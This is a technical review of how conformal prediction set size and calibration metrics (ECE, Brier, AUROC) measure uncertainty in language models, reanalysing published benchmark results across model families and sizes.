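Ye and colleagues use set size to measure certainty, and conclude that a more accurate model may be less certain than a less accurate one. Their main evidence comes from eleven open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2023 or early 2024. The claim holds for some pairs of models, but the four examples they emphasize depend on how they score the options and on the two options they added, which are never correct.

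### Accuracy and set size for eleven models

Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the average set size out of six options. The set sizes are averages over LAC, APS and three prompts.

| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | Dialogue | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 64.3 / 2.80 | 91.5 / 1.74 | 91.0 / 2.02 | 73.9 / 1.94 | 49.3 / 2.37 | 74.0 / 2.17 |
| Yi-6B | 57.6 / 3.20 | 86.0 / 1.92 | 76.5 / 1.88 | 58.7 / 2.85 | 66.1 / 1.96 | 69.0 / 2.36 |
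| Gemma-7B | 62.2 / 2.72 | 85.3 / 1.88 | 73.6 / 2.04 | 66.8 / 2.14 | 40.8 / 3.11 | 65.7 / 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 2.80 | 81.9 / 1.75 | 62.9 / 2.48 | 53.2 / 2.71 | 62.2 / 2.40 | 64.1 / 2.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.5 / 3.06 | 77.2 / 2.24 | 59.7 / 2.72 | 52.7 / 2.55 | 60.1 / 2.24 | 60.4 / 2.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.2 / 3.26 | 83.9 / 2.15 | 63.7 / 2.28 | 64.0 / 2.51 | 32.5 / 2.92 | 59.9 / 2.63 |
| InternLM-7B | 48.4 / 3.49 | 73.9 / 2.19 | 46.2 / 3.28 | 43.7 / 3.63 | 34.4 / 4.47 | 49.3 / 3.41 |
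| Llama-2-7B | 45.6 / 3.20 | 65.8 / 2.39 | 43.1 / 3.27 | 32.6 / 3.26 | 45.6 / 3.30 | 46.5 / 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.7 / 3.34 | 65.4 / 2.77 | 42.7 / 3.06 | 33.5 / 3.40 | 42.2 / 3.08 | 45.9 / 3.13 |
| MPT-7B | 29.5 / 3.53 | 31.7 / 3.46 | 25.5 / 3.60 | 24.4 / 3.59 | 24.9 / 3.66 | 27.2 / 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 23.8 / 3.90 | 25.0 / 3.60 | 24.9 / 3.66 | 25.9 / 3.64 | 24.7 / 3.92 | 24.8 / 3.75 |

A model that spread its probability at random over options A to D would need 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 options on average to reach 90% coverage. MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, whose accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, have set sizes near or slightly above 3.6.

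In the last column, accuracy and set size rank the models in almost the same order. Only InternLM-7B is out of place, ranking seventh on accuracy and ninth on set size. The two orders differ more on individual tasks, and Ye and colleagues point out four pairs in which one model is 10 to 19 percentage points more accurate but has larger sets.

### The four reversals

An appendix to the benchmark lists the LAC and APS results separately. The table below is recomputed from that appendix, and Ye and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves. Each cell gives the more accurate model first. The last column comes from their test without "I don't know" and "None of the above", and again averages LAC and APS.

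| Task and models | Accuracy (%) | Published set size | LAC set size | APS set size | APS coverage (%) | Set size with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0, 76.5 | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 3.03, 2.22 | 99.2, 94.9 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Dialogue: InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7, 24.4 | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.71, 3.55 | 90.2, 90.7 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| MMLU: Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2, 45.6 | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 3.70, 3.35 | 95.0, 92.3 | 2.78, 3.45 |
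| Summaries: InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4, 24.7 | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 4.51, 3.91 | 90.1, 90.8 | 3.69, 3.77 |

Under LAC alone, three of the four reversals vanish, and only the one between InternLM-7B and Falcon-7B on summaries remains. That one vanishes too when the questions have only their four original options. InternLM-7B picked one of the two added options on 4.3% of summaries, more than any of the other ten models. Its sets there were also larger than guessing among A to D would require, so many of them must have included an option that is never correct. With four options, none of the reversals remains, even with APS in the average. (Ye and colleagues report only set sizes for this test, so its coverage is unknown.)

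The same appendix allows a broader comparison of how the eleven models rank by accuracy and by set size, with the smallest sets ranked first. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly. For LAC sets, the correlation is 0.90 on MMLU, 1.00 on CosmosQA, 0.97 on HellaSwag, 0.92 on dialogue and 0.83 on summaries. For APS sets, it is 0.71, 0.64, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.80 on the same tasks, in the same order.

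A more accurate model can need larger sets, and summarization shows this better than the example Ye and colleagues chose. On that task, Llama-2-7B is 13 points more accurate than Qwen-7B, yet its sets are larger under LAC (3.45 against 2.93), under APS (3.15 against 2.91) and, narrowly, with four options (2.93 against 2.84). LAC coverage is about 90% for both. One possible explanation for the reversal is that Qwen-7B assigns low probability to the two random summaries but often assigns a higher probability to the false summary than to the sound one. That would produce low accuracy and fairly small sets. Such reversals are exceptions among these models, and no other reversal under LAC involves a wider gap in accuracy.

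Later work, *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025), applied the same measure to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and similarly found a strong inverse relationship between accuracy and set size.

### Why APS gives an accurate model large sets

Qwen-14B gets 91% of HellaSwag questions right. Its LAC sets contain 1.01 options on average and its APS sets contain 3.03, even though both rules use the same probabilities.

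The difference comes from how APS scores a confident right answer. The APS score of the top option is that option's probability, so a right answer with a probability of 0.999 scores 0.999, even though a high score is supposed to mean that the answer looks implausible. When a model is usually right and very confident, most calibration scores are close to 1, and so is the threshold. The algorithm then keeps adding options until their total probability is nearly 1.

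Suppose a model gets 91 of 100 calibration questions right and gives the top option at least 0.90 each time. If its wrong answers have higher LAC scores than its right ones, the LAC threshold is at most 0.10, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.90 to enter a set. Suppose the APS threshold is 0.998. A new question has these option probabilities:

| Option probability | Running total (APS score) | In the LAC set? | In the APS set? |
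|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 0.950 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.980 | No | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.992 | No | Yes |
| 0.005 | 0.997 | No | Yes |
| 0.002 | 0.999 | No | No |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | No | No |

APS adds three options that together have less than 5% of the probability. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) attributes oversized APS sets to such small probabilities, whose order is mostly random. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, one classifier's APS sets held 19 classes on average. Penalizing low-ranked classes cut the average to 2 at the same coverage.

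When the top option's probability is above 0.998, the rule for empty sets puts it back, which pushes coverage well over 90%.

The original APS score reduces this problem by counting only a random share $u$, between 0 and 1, of the option's own probability:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{y' :\, p_{y'} > p_y} p_{y'} + u\,p_y$$

With the random term, a right answer with a probability of 0.999 can score anything from 0 to 0.999, so scores for confident right answers no longer cluster just below 1. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the term is included to make coverage exact. Ye and colleagues leave it out, as does the introduction by Angelopoulos and Bates that they follow. Maneriker, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction*, note that the version without it is easier to explain but may produce larger sets.

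As with REPLUG's sets, unequal coverage means that the sizes are not comparable. Across the eleven models and five tasks, LAC coverage stayed between 88.5% and 91.6%, while APS coverage ranged from 89.1% to 99.2%. Averaging the two rules carries the excess coverage of APS into the published figure, and the effect is largest for accurate, confident models. Their results for larger models and for chat models use the same average. (Unequal coverage doesn't explain the dialogue reversal, where the two rules disagree by small amounts at nearly equal coverage.)

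APS covers easy and hard cases more evenly than LAC, an advantage that average set size doesn't show. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) examined the 5% of ImageNet classes whose coverage was furthest from the target. For one classifier, coverage in those classes was off by an average of 23 percentage points with LAC and 16 with APS. Someone who needs reliable sets for hard cases may reasonably accept the larger sets APS produces. LAC is better for ranking models by set size because its coverage is nearly the same for every model.

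### Why set size does not measure calibration

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number, $T$, before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities and values below 1 sharpen them. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but confidence and calibration can change greatly. If set size measured calibration, it would have to change with them.

With two options, LAC sets do not change at all. Let an option have probability $p$, and the other $1-p$. After temperature scaling, its probability is

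$$g(p) = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

For any positive $T$, $g$ increases with $p$, and it is the same function for every question. The LAC score changes from $1-p$ to $1-g(p)$, so if one answer scored lower than another before, it still does, even if the two belong to different questions.

Because the order hasn't changed, the same calibration answer sets the threshold, and the same options in each test question fall at or below it as before scaling. If a set is empty, the algorithm adds the same top option as before. Every set therefore stays the same, and so does the average size.

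For example, suppose a model answers two-option questions with 70% confidence and gets 70% right, so its ECE is 0. With $T = 0.39$, its confidence rises to 90% and its ECE to 0.20. At 90% coverage, its sets contain both options at either temperature. The proof also works for APS without the random term, since the less likely option always scores 1 and the more likely option's score rises with $p$.

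With more than two options, an answer's probability after temperature scaling depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 on two questions, and the other options have 0.20 each on the first question and 0.55, 0.03 and 0.02 on the second. With $T = 0.5$, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.57 on the first question and falls to 0.34 on the second. Temperature scaling can therefore change how answers to different questions rank by probability, and it can change the size of the prediction sets.

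Ye and colleagues varied the temperature for InternLM-7B from 0.2 to 10 on questions with six answer options, and both set size and coverage stayed fairly stable. They count this as an advantage, and write that conformal prediction penalizes the overconfidence caused by a low temperature by producing large sets. But if the sets are about as large at every temperature, overconfidence can't be the reason for their size. A better explanation is that InternLM-7B often ranks wrong answers above right ones, which changing the temperature can't fix.

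The stability depends on the scoring rule and the number of possible answers. Dabah and Tirer tested a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, before and after choosing the temperature that minimized ECE. The average LAC set shrank from 1.62 to 1.57 classes, but the average APS set grew from 5.31 to 9.14. Flattening the probabilities lowers the APS threshold, but it usually lowers the running totals of typical images even more, so more classes fit under the threshold.

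Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, tried six calibration methods on the same kind of classifier. All six reduced its ECE and enlarged its APS sets. Temperature scaling, for instance, cut ECE from 8.8% to 3.6% and increased APS set size from 4.91 to 6.69. A small APS set can therefore be a sign of overconfidence. For LAC, they found no clear relationship between calibration and set size.

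Temperature matters even more when the possible answers are all the tokens in a model's vocabulary. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied APS to Gemma-2B's 256,000 tokens and got sets averaging 847 tokens. Removing tokens that the model practically never uses cut the average to 142. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 then cut it to 8.7, with coverage still about 90%. The stability that Ye and colleagues found with six options does not hold here.

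### Set size compared with entropy

Entropy changes with temperature, because it depends directly on the probabilities. To compare it with set size, Ye and colleagues convert it to perplexity, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. Perplexity runs from 1, when one option has all the probability, to the number of options, when all are equally likely. A split of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 has a perplexity of 2.56. Raising the top probability to 0.90 lowers the perplexity to 1.54, whether or not the top option is correct.

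The table gives their results for InternLM-7B.

| Task | Set size | Coverage (%) | Perplexity | Coverage with perplexity as set size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.49 | 90.7 | 2.89 | 83.4 |
| CosmosQA | 2.19 | 93.3 | 2.39 | 95.5 |
| HellaSwag | 3.28 | 90.1 | 3.97 | 96.3 |
| Dialogue | 3.63 | 90.4 | 3.42 | 86.8 |
| Summaries | 4.47 | 90.3 | 4.33 | 87.1 |

Averaged over the tasks, perplexity and set size are almost identical, at 3.40 and 3.41. But perplexity does not guarantee coverage, and on MMLU its coverage is well below 90%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to entropy not reflecting accuracy, since swapping the same probabilities between options could change accuracy but would not change entropy. Nguyen and colleagues give the same reason for choosing conformal prediction.

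Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, whereas set size also depends heavily on accuracy. Evaluators who already report accuracy and want a separate measure of spread will learn more from entropy, but those who plan to show users a short list of answers should use set size.

On MMLU, dialogue and summaries, InternLM-7B's perplexity is lower than its set size, which suggests that its probabilities are too concentrated. Its top-answer probabilities also have a higher ECE on those three tasks (15.8%, 12.5% and 9.6%) than on CosmosQA (1.4%) and HellaSwag (3.8%).

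Ye and colleagues also compare ECE across methods for InternLM-7B. The averages are 8.35% for conformal prediction, 8.46% for entropy and 8.61% for the top option's probability, and all three are 15.83% on MMLU. Differences this small, from one model, don't support their conclusion that conformal prediction is more reliable.

### Set size and confident errors

The best argument for set size is that it accounts for models being confidently wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty measures for language models capture only how consistent a model's answers are. A model that gives the same false answer every time therefore gets a low uncertainty score. Conformal prediction uses an answer key, so a scoring method that favors false answers needs larger sets to reach the same coverage. Their argument is about methods for measuring uncertainty, but it applies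 equally to models compared under one scoring rule.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, with probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. They differ on the 20 they get wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of its wrong top answer | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Probabilities of the other two | 0.15 each | 0.01 each |
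| Lowest probability LAC must admit for 90% coverage | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average set size | 1.2 | 4 |

To reach 90% coverage, the sets must include the correct answer on some of the questions the model got wrong. For model B, this requires including options with a probability of 0.01, so every set contains all four options. Model A's sets contain two options on the 20 questions it got wrong and one on the rest. Both models end up with 100% coverage because each model's errors are all alike. The two models have the same accuracy, and mean entropy would make model B look more certain.

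This fits the proof about temperature. Making a model more confident on every question has little or no effect on the size of LAC sets. The sets grow when a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which is a failure of discrimination.

InternLM-7B's results on MMLU show that set size separates easier questions from harder ones. The table shows how often the model's top answer was right.

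| Number of options in the set | Accuracy with LAC sets (%) | Accuracy with APS sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 92.7 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 40.1 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| 6 | 13.4 | No sets |

The sets of one in the first row look certain to the user, but the 90% coverage rate doesn't hold for them. A set of one contains only the top answer, so its coverage equals that answer's accuracy. When LAC returned a single answer, it was wrong about one time in five, even though overall coverage was 89.4%.

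Set size also misses confident errors when they are rare enough. Qwen-14B gets 91.5% of CosmosQA questions right, so LAC can reach 90% coverage with the top answer alone, and the average set size is 1.00 regardless of how confident the model is on the other 8.5%. An evaluator who cares about those errors needs to set a lower target error rate for LAC, such as 0.05 or 0.02.

A single error rate also hides differences between questions. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, an error rate of 0.3 gives a threshold of 0.55. The question with a 55% favorite and the one with a 90% favorite both get sets of one. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, recommend using each option's conformal p-value instead:

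$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x, y)\}}{n+1}$$

An option's p-value is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own. The runner-up has a p-value of 0.3 in the first question and 0.1 in the second, so the model is less certain about the first. In their classification experiments, summaries of these p-values often ranked questions more usefully than set size at a single error rate. Whether they also beat summaries of the plain probabilities depended on the task and the scoring rule.

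### Differences too small to interpret

Ye and colleagues report no error bars, and in two of their four reversals the average set sizes differ by only 0.04 and 0.06 options. If set sizes vary by about one option from question to question, the average over 5,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.014. A new random split would also move the threshold, adding to the error.

On summaries, Llama-2-70B's LAC set size ranged from 2.08 to 2.21 across the three prompts, and DeepSeek-67B's ranged from 2.03 to 2.18. These differences between prompts are at least twice as large as the reversals on dialogue and MMLU, and about as large as the 0.14 reversal on HellaSwag.

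Error bars for the split take very little computation, because the evaluator only reshuffles the stored probabilities and recalculates the threshold, without running the model again. Dabah and Tirer did this 100 times for each result, and *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports the mean and standard deviation of set size over 50 trials. Measuring variation between prompts requires new model runs, which Ye and colleagues already had.

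### Checks before relying on a set size

1. Compare coverage first. If one model's sets cover 99% of correct answers and another's cover 95%, their sizes can't rank the two models.
2. Look for separate LAC and APS results, and find out whether APS includes the random term. If the two rules rank the models differently, an average of them settles nothing.
3. Find out what happens to empty sets. Dabah and Tirer report average LAC sizes of 0.91 on an easy image task, which is possible only if empty sets count as zero. Under the rule Ye and colleagues use, the minimum is 1.
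4. Calculate the size that guessing would give, which is the target coverage times the number of options that can be correct. A larger figure suggests that options that are never correct are filling the sets.
5. Compare accuracy with the target coverage. If accuracy is higher, LAC sets will be close to 1 whatever the model's confidence in its errors, and only a lower error rate will reveal a difference.
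6. Compare the difference between models with the variation across splits and prompts. Without those figures, treat a gap of about 0.1 options as a tie.
7. Use ECE or the Brier score for any claim about calibration, and check that the evaluator calculated it from the same probabilities as the sets.

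## Comparing models of different sizes

Ye and colleagues' averages mostly suggest that larger models are more certain than smaller ones, although they also conclude that larger models may be less certain. In all five model families that they tested at more than one size, the larger models had smaller prediction sets. Studies of calibration usually report improvement with size too, but larger models are also right more often, and higher accuracy can improve a calibration score even if the model's confidence hasn't changed.

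### What a fair comparison needs

Two models with different parameter counts usually also differ in other ways, such as training data, tokenizer and later training stages. Comparing members of one family removes many of these differences, though developers often train the larger members on more text. Pythia, a family built for research, is an exception because its developers trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same order.

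The questions and prompt format should also be the same for every size, and the format shouldn't reward a weak model's biases. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA put the correct option first in all 817 questions, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%. Without the shuffle, a small model that favored the first option could have looked both accurate and rightly confident.

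Accuracy is harder to deal with. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $a$. Then

$$\text{ECE} = |c - a| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2.$$

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary models that are always 90% confident.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
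| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

ECE and the Brier score improve greatly from the first model to the last, but all three models express the same confidence in every answer, so their confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If these were three sizes of one model, it would be misleading to say that the largest was better at judging its own answers. Evaluators can guard against this by comparing sizes at equal accuracy where possible, and by reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on how often the model is right.

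### Set size in five families

The table gives the averages that Ye and colleagues report over their five tasks. The last column is from their test without "I don't know" and "None of the above".

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Set size with six options | Set size with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 42.3 | 3.38 | 3.31 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9 | 2.63 | 2.33 |
| Qwen-14B | 74.0 | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| Qwen-72B | 78.1 | 2.06 | 1.69 |
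| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 | 3.09 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.2 | 2.16 | 1.89 |
| Yi-6B | 69.0 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Yi-34B | 81.5 | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9 | 3.13 | 3.22 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 71.7 | 2.15 | 1.89 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8 | 3.75 | 3.76 |
| Falcon-40B | 34.5 | 3.48 | 3.55 |

Set size falls at every step up in size, with or without the two extra options. The claim that larger models may be less certain therefore rests on single tasks. Comparing each model with the next size up in its family, on each of the five tasks, gives 40 comparisons. The larger model has the larger sets in five of them:

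| Task | Smaller and larger model | Set sizes with six options | Set sizes with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 3.20, 3.26 | 3.43, 2.78 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-14B, Qwen-72B | 1.74, 1.90 | 1.41, 1.52 |
| Dialogue | Qwen-14B, Qwen-72B | 1.94, 2.09 | 1.67, 1.59 |
| Summaries | Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B | 2.24, 2.25 | 2.18, 2.07 |
| HellaSwag | Yi-6B, Yi-34B | 1.88, 1.90 | 1.77, 1.52 |

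Three of these gaps are below 0.1 options and are best treated as ties. On summaries, Llama-2-70B was also less accurate than Llama-2-13B, so that gap doesn't show a better model being less certain. Without the two options that are never correct, four of the five reversals disappear and no new ones appear.

The APS rule probably explains the one remaining reversal, on CosmosQA. Qwen-14B's LAC sets average 1.00 on this task, the minimum, and Qwen-72B is more accurate, so its LAC sets should also be close to 1. In that case, its published average of 1.90 across LAC and APS implies APS sets of about 2.8, compared with 2.47 for Qwen-14B. APS tends to give large sets to models that are accurate and very confident, so Qwen-72B's larger sets may reflect greater confidence rather than greater uncertainty. Separate LAC and APS results for Qwen-72B would settle this, but Ye and colleagues don't publish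 them.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, Qwen-72B is less accurate than Qwen-14B but has a smaller average set size (1.80 against 2.02). Large APS sets inflate Qwen-14B's average, so its higher average is not evidence that it has difficulty with the task.

Ye and colleagues also tested written answers, using 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used conformal prediction to select a set from them. Sets contained 5.02 answers on average for Qwen-7B, 3.83 for Qwen-14B and 2.63 for Qwen-72B. Coverage rose with model size, from 77.9% to 82.8% and 88.9%, but stayed below the 90% target. Unequal coverage would normally rule out a comparison of set sizes. Here, the larger models included a correct answer more often while using fewer answers, so the difference in coverage can't explain their smaller sets. The same holds for Llama-2, where sets fell from 3.06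 answers at 7 billion parameters to 2.40 at 13 billion.

### Set size in vision-language models

*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* applied the same kind of test to questions with images. It used six datasets on subjects from school science to medicine, set aside half of each for calibration, and targeted 90% coverage. The table gives averages over the datasets for four model families, with the smallest model first.

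| Family and parameters | Accuracy (%) | LAC set size | APS set size | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3: 1B, 2B, 8B | 40.0, 51.1, 56.8 | 4.2, 3.6, 3.2 | 4.8, 4.4, 4.2 | 1.18, 0.93, 0.61 |
| Gemma 3: 4B, 12B, 27B | 41.9, 49.9, 54.3 | 4.4, 4.0, 3.7 | 4.8, 4.8, 4.3 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL: 3B, 72B | 43.0, 55.5 | 4.0, 3.6 | 4.4, 4.6 | 1.38, 0.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5: 7B, 13B | 32.4, 35.8 | 4.7, 4.6 | 4.8, 4.8 | 1.28, 1.06 |

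LAC sets shrink with size in every family. APS sets shrink in two families, stay level in LLaVA-1.5 and grow in Qwen2.5-VL, although the 72-billion-parameter model is 12.5 points more accurate than the small one. (The study also used a third rule, the gap between the two highest probabilities. As published, its formula gives every option in a question the same score, so it couldn't select a set.)

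The study describes smaller sets and lower entropy as better calibration, and concludes that models with more knowledge are also better at recognizing what they don't know. Neither measure supports that conclusion. Gemma 3 has the lowest entropies in the table, and these set a minimum for its average confidence, which is always at least 1 minus half the average entropy in bits. Even if the published entropies use natural logarithms, which gives the weaker bound, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 must have been at least about 87% confident on average. It was right 42% of the time, so its ECE, averaged over the datasets, was at least 0.44. For the 27-billion-parameter version, average confidence was at least 94%, accuracy was 54%, and ECE was at least 0.40. Both models were therefore badly overconfident, although the larger one needed smaller sets.

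Comparisons across model families are weaker because some of the listed sizes are doubtful. The study lists both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano at 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI has not published their sizes. It lists Llama 4 Scout at 7 billion, whereas Meta gives 109 billion, of which 17 billion are active for each token.

### Early evidence that calibration improves with size

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They trained each model on 850 billion tokens, so the larger models had no advantage in data. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, calibration improved with size, whether or not the prompt included worked examples. They calculated ECE from only the top answer to each question, using ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

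Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-Bench tasks. This counts against the effect in the table of imaginary models as an explanation, although accuracy also rose with size. If confidence had been the same on every task, ECE would have been much higher on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. The option probabilities seem to have been lower on harder questions, as calibration requires.

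Zhu and colleagues measured ECE on three tasks for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the first, the model predicted one randomly chosen token in ordinary text. ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and size made little difference. The second tested factual knowledge by having the model predict the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage. Larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated. The third task was MMLU, where accuracy was barely above chance at every size but ECE fell steadily as size increased.

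The MMLU result is close to a comparison at equal accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia models may be more aware of what they can do. A simpler explanation is that these models' probabilities were flatter, which lowers ECE when a model is guessing. The larger models were less overconfident, which is useful, but this is not evidence of better discrimination.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on other model families and found that ECE fell as size increased in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5. The original LLaMA did not always follow this trend, and they concluded that factors other than size can influence it.

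### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Option probabilities are available only if someone has written the options. For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. To calculate it:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Put the question and that answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is true or false.
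3. Read the probability of the option that stands for "true".

They tested P(True) on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. With worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was well calibrated, and most measures of its quality improved with model size. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Including several other sampled answers in the prompt alongside the one being evaluated also helped.

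In the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than its answers overall, so P(True) has practical value. Kadavath and colleagues take the trend across model sizes as a sign that checking answers improves faster than producing them. That conclusion needs some caution because each model checked its own answers. Larger models' answers are more often right, which by itself changes the Brier score. A cleaner test would have every model check the same set of answers, perhaps in addition to its own.

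### Stated confidence barely changes with size

Shen studied verbalized confidence in eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model had to give an answer letter and state its confidence as a whole number. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and the shuffled version of TruthfulQA. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5, the family with the most sizes.

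| Parameters | ARC accuracy (%) | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7 | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5 | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9 | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0 | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9 | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2 | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8 | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5 | 0.129 | 0.629 |

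Larger models have much lower ECE, but their stated confidence is almost the same. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets. Shen concludes that calibration improves because accuracy rises toward a fixed level of confidence, and the TruthfulQA results support this. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, average confidence on TruthfulQA was about 86% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 91% for the largest. Since confidence rose slightly, the whole improvement in ECE came from the 56-point gain in accuracy.

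The one exception is the step from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on ARC. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but ECE got slightly worse because average confidence rose even more, from about 88% to 98%.

A fixed level of confidence also means that a good ECE won't carry over to harder questions. The 14-billion-parameter model has an ECE of 0.023 on ARC and 0.129 on TruthfulQA, where it is right less often. A large model may look well calibrated on an easy benchmark only because its accuracy there happens to be close to its fixed confidence.

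Discrimination improved with size in Qwen2.5, though only to about 0.65. The pattern was less regular in the other families. Llama's AUROC on ARC stayed between 0.53 and 0.54 from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3's rose from 0.516 to 0.544 and then fell to 0.509, while its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 89.2%. At 12 billion parameters, Gemma 3's stated confidence was therefore almost useless for finding its errors on ARC, despite its high accuracy.

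Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models on TruthfulQA, and their median confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. The results cover only multiple-choice questions and compressed versions of fairly small models. The smallest Llama model gave a usable confidence for only about 72% of its answers, so its ECE covers only a subset of the questions. All eleven models are instruction-tuned, and tuning may change how calibration varies with size.

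### A comparison at equal accuracy

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy when comparing three tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They used 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions that the models either all got right (780) or all got wrong (656), so each model had an accuracy of 54.3%. The Brier score got worse with size, increasing a lot from the 8- to the 12-billion-parameter model and less from there to Phi-4.

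The Brier score here describes probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right, rather than the models' own answer probabilities. The researchers trained these probes on 1,000 easy questions, where the models were right more than 90% of the time, and then applied them to hard ones. They wanted to show that such probes become overconfident and to find a remedy. Hager and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as evidence that larger models are worse calibrated once accuracy is equal.

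The table gives results on the full MMLU-Pro test for the probes that read the activations after the model has answered.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 36.6 | 52.6 | 68.0 |
| Brier score | 0.423 | 0.387 | 0.265 |
| ECE | 0.455 | 0.406 | 0.261 |
| Accuracy plus ECE | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

On all the questions, the Brier score improves with size. The last row, calculated from the published figures, gives the highest possible average confidence for each probe. If the probes were about this confident on the matched questions too, the formula for constant confidence, with accuracy fixed at 0.543, gives Brier scores of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.41. These scores show the same pattern of a large step followed by a small one. So the result may mean only that the probes for the two larger models had learned to give higher numbers.

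The matching method adds a bias. The matched questions are easier than average for Llama, which gets 54.3% of them right compared with 36.6% overall, and harder than average for Phi-4, which gets 54.3% right compared with 68.0% overall. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong unusually often tends to make it look overconfident, even if its confidence matches its accuracy on the full test. Hager and colleagues note that agreement probably favors the very easiest and hardest questions.

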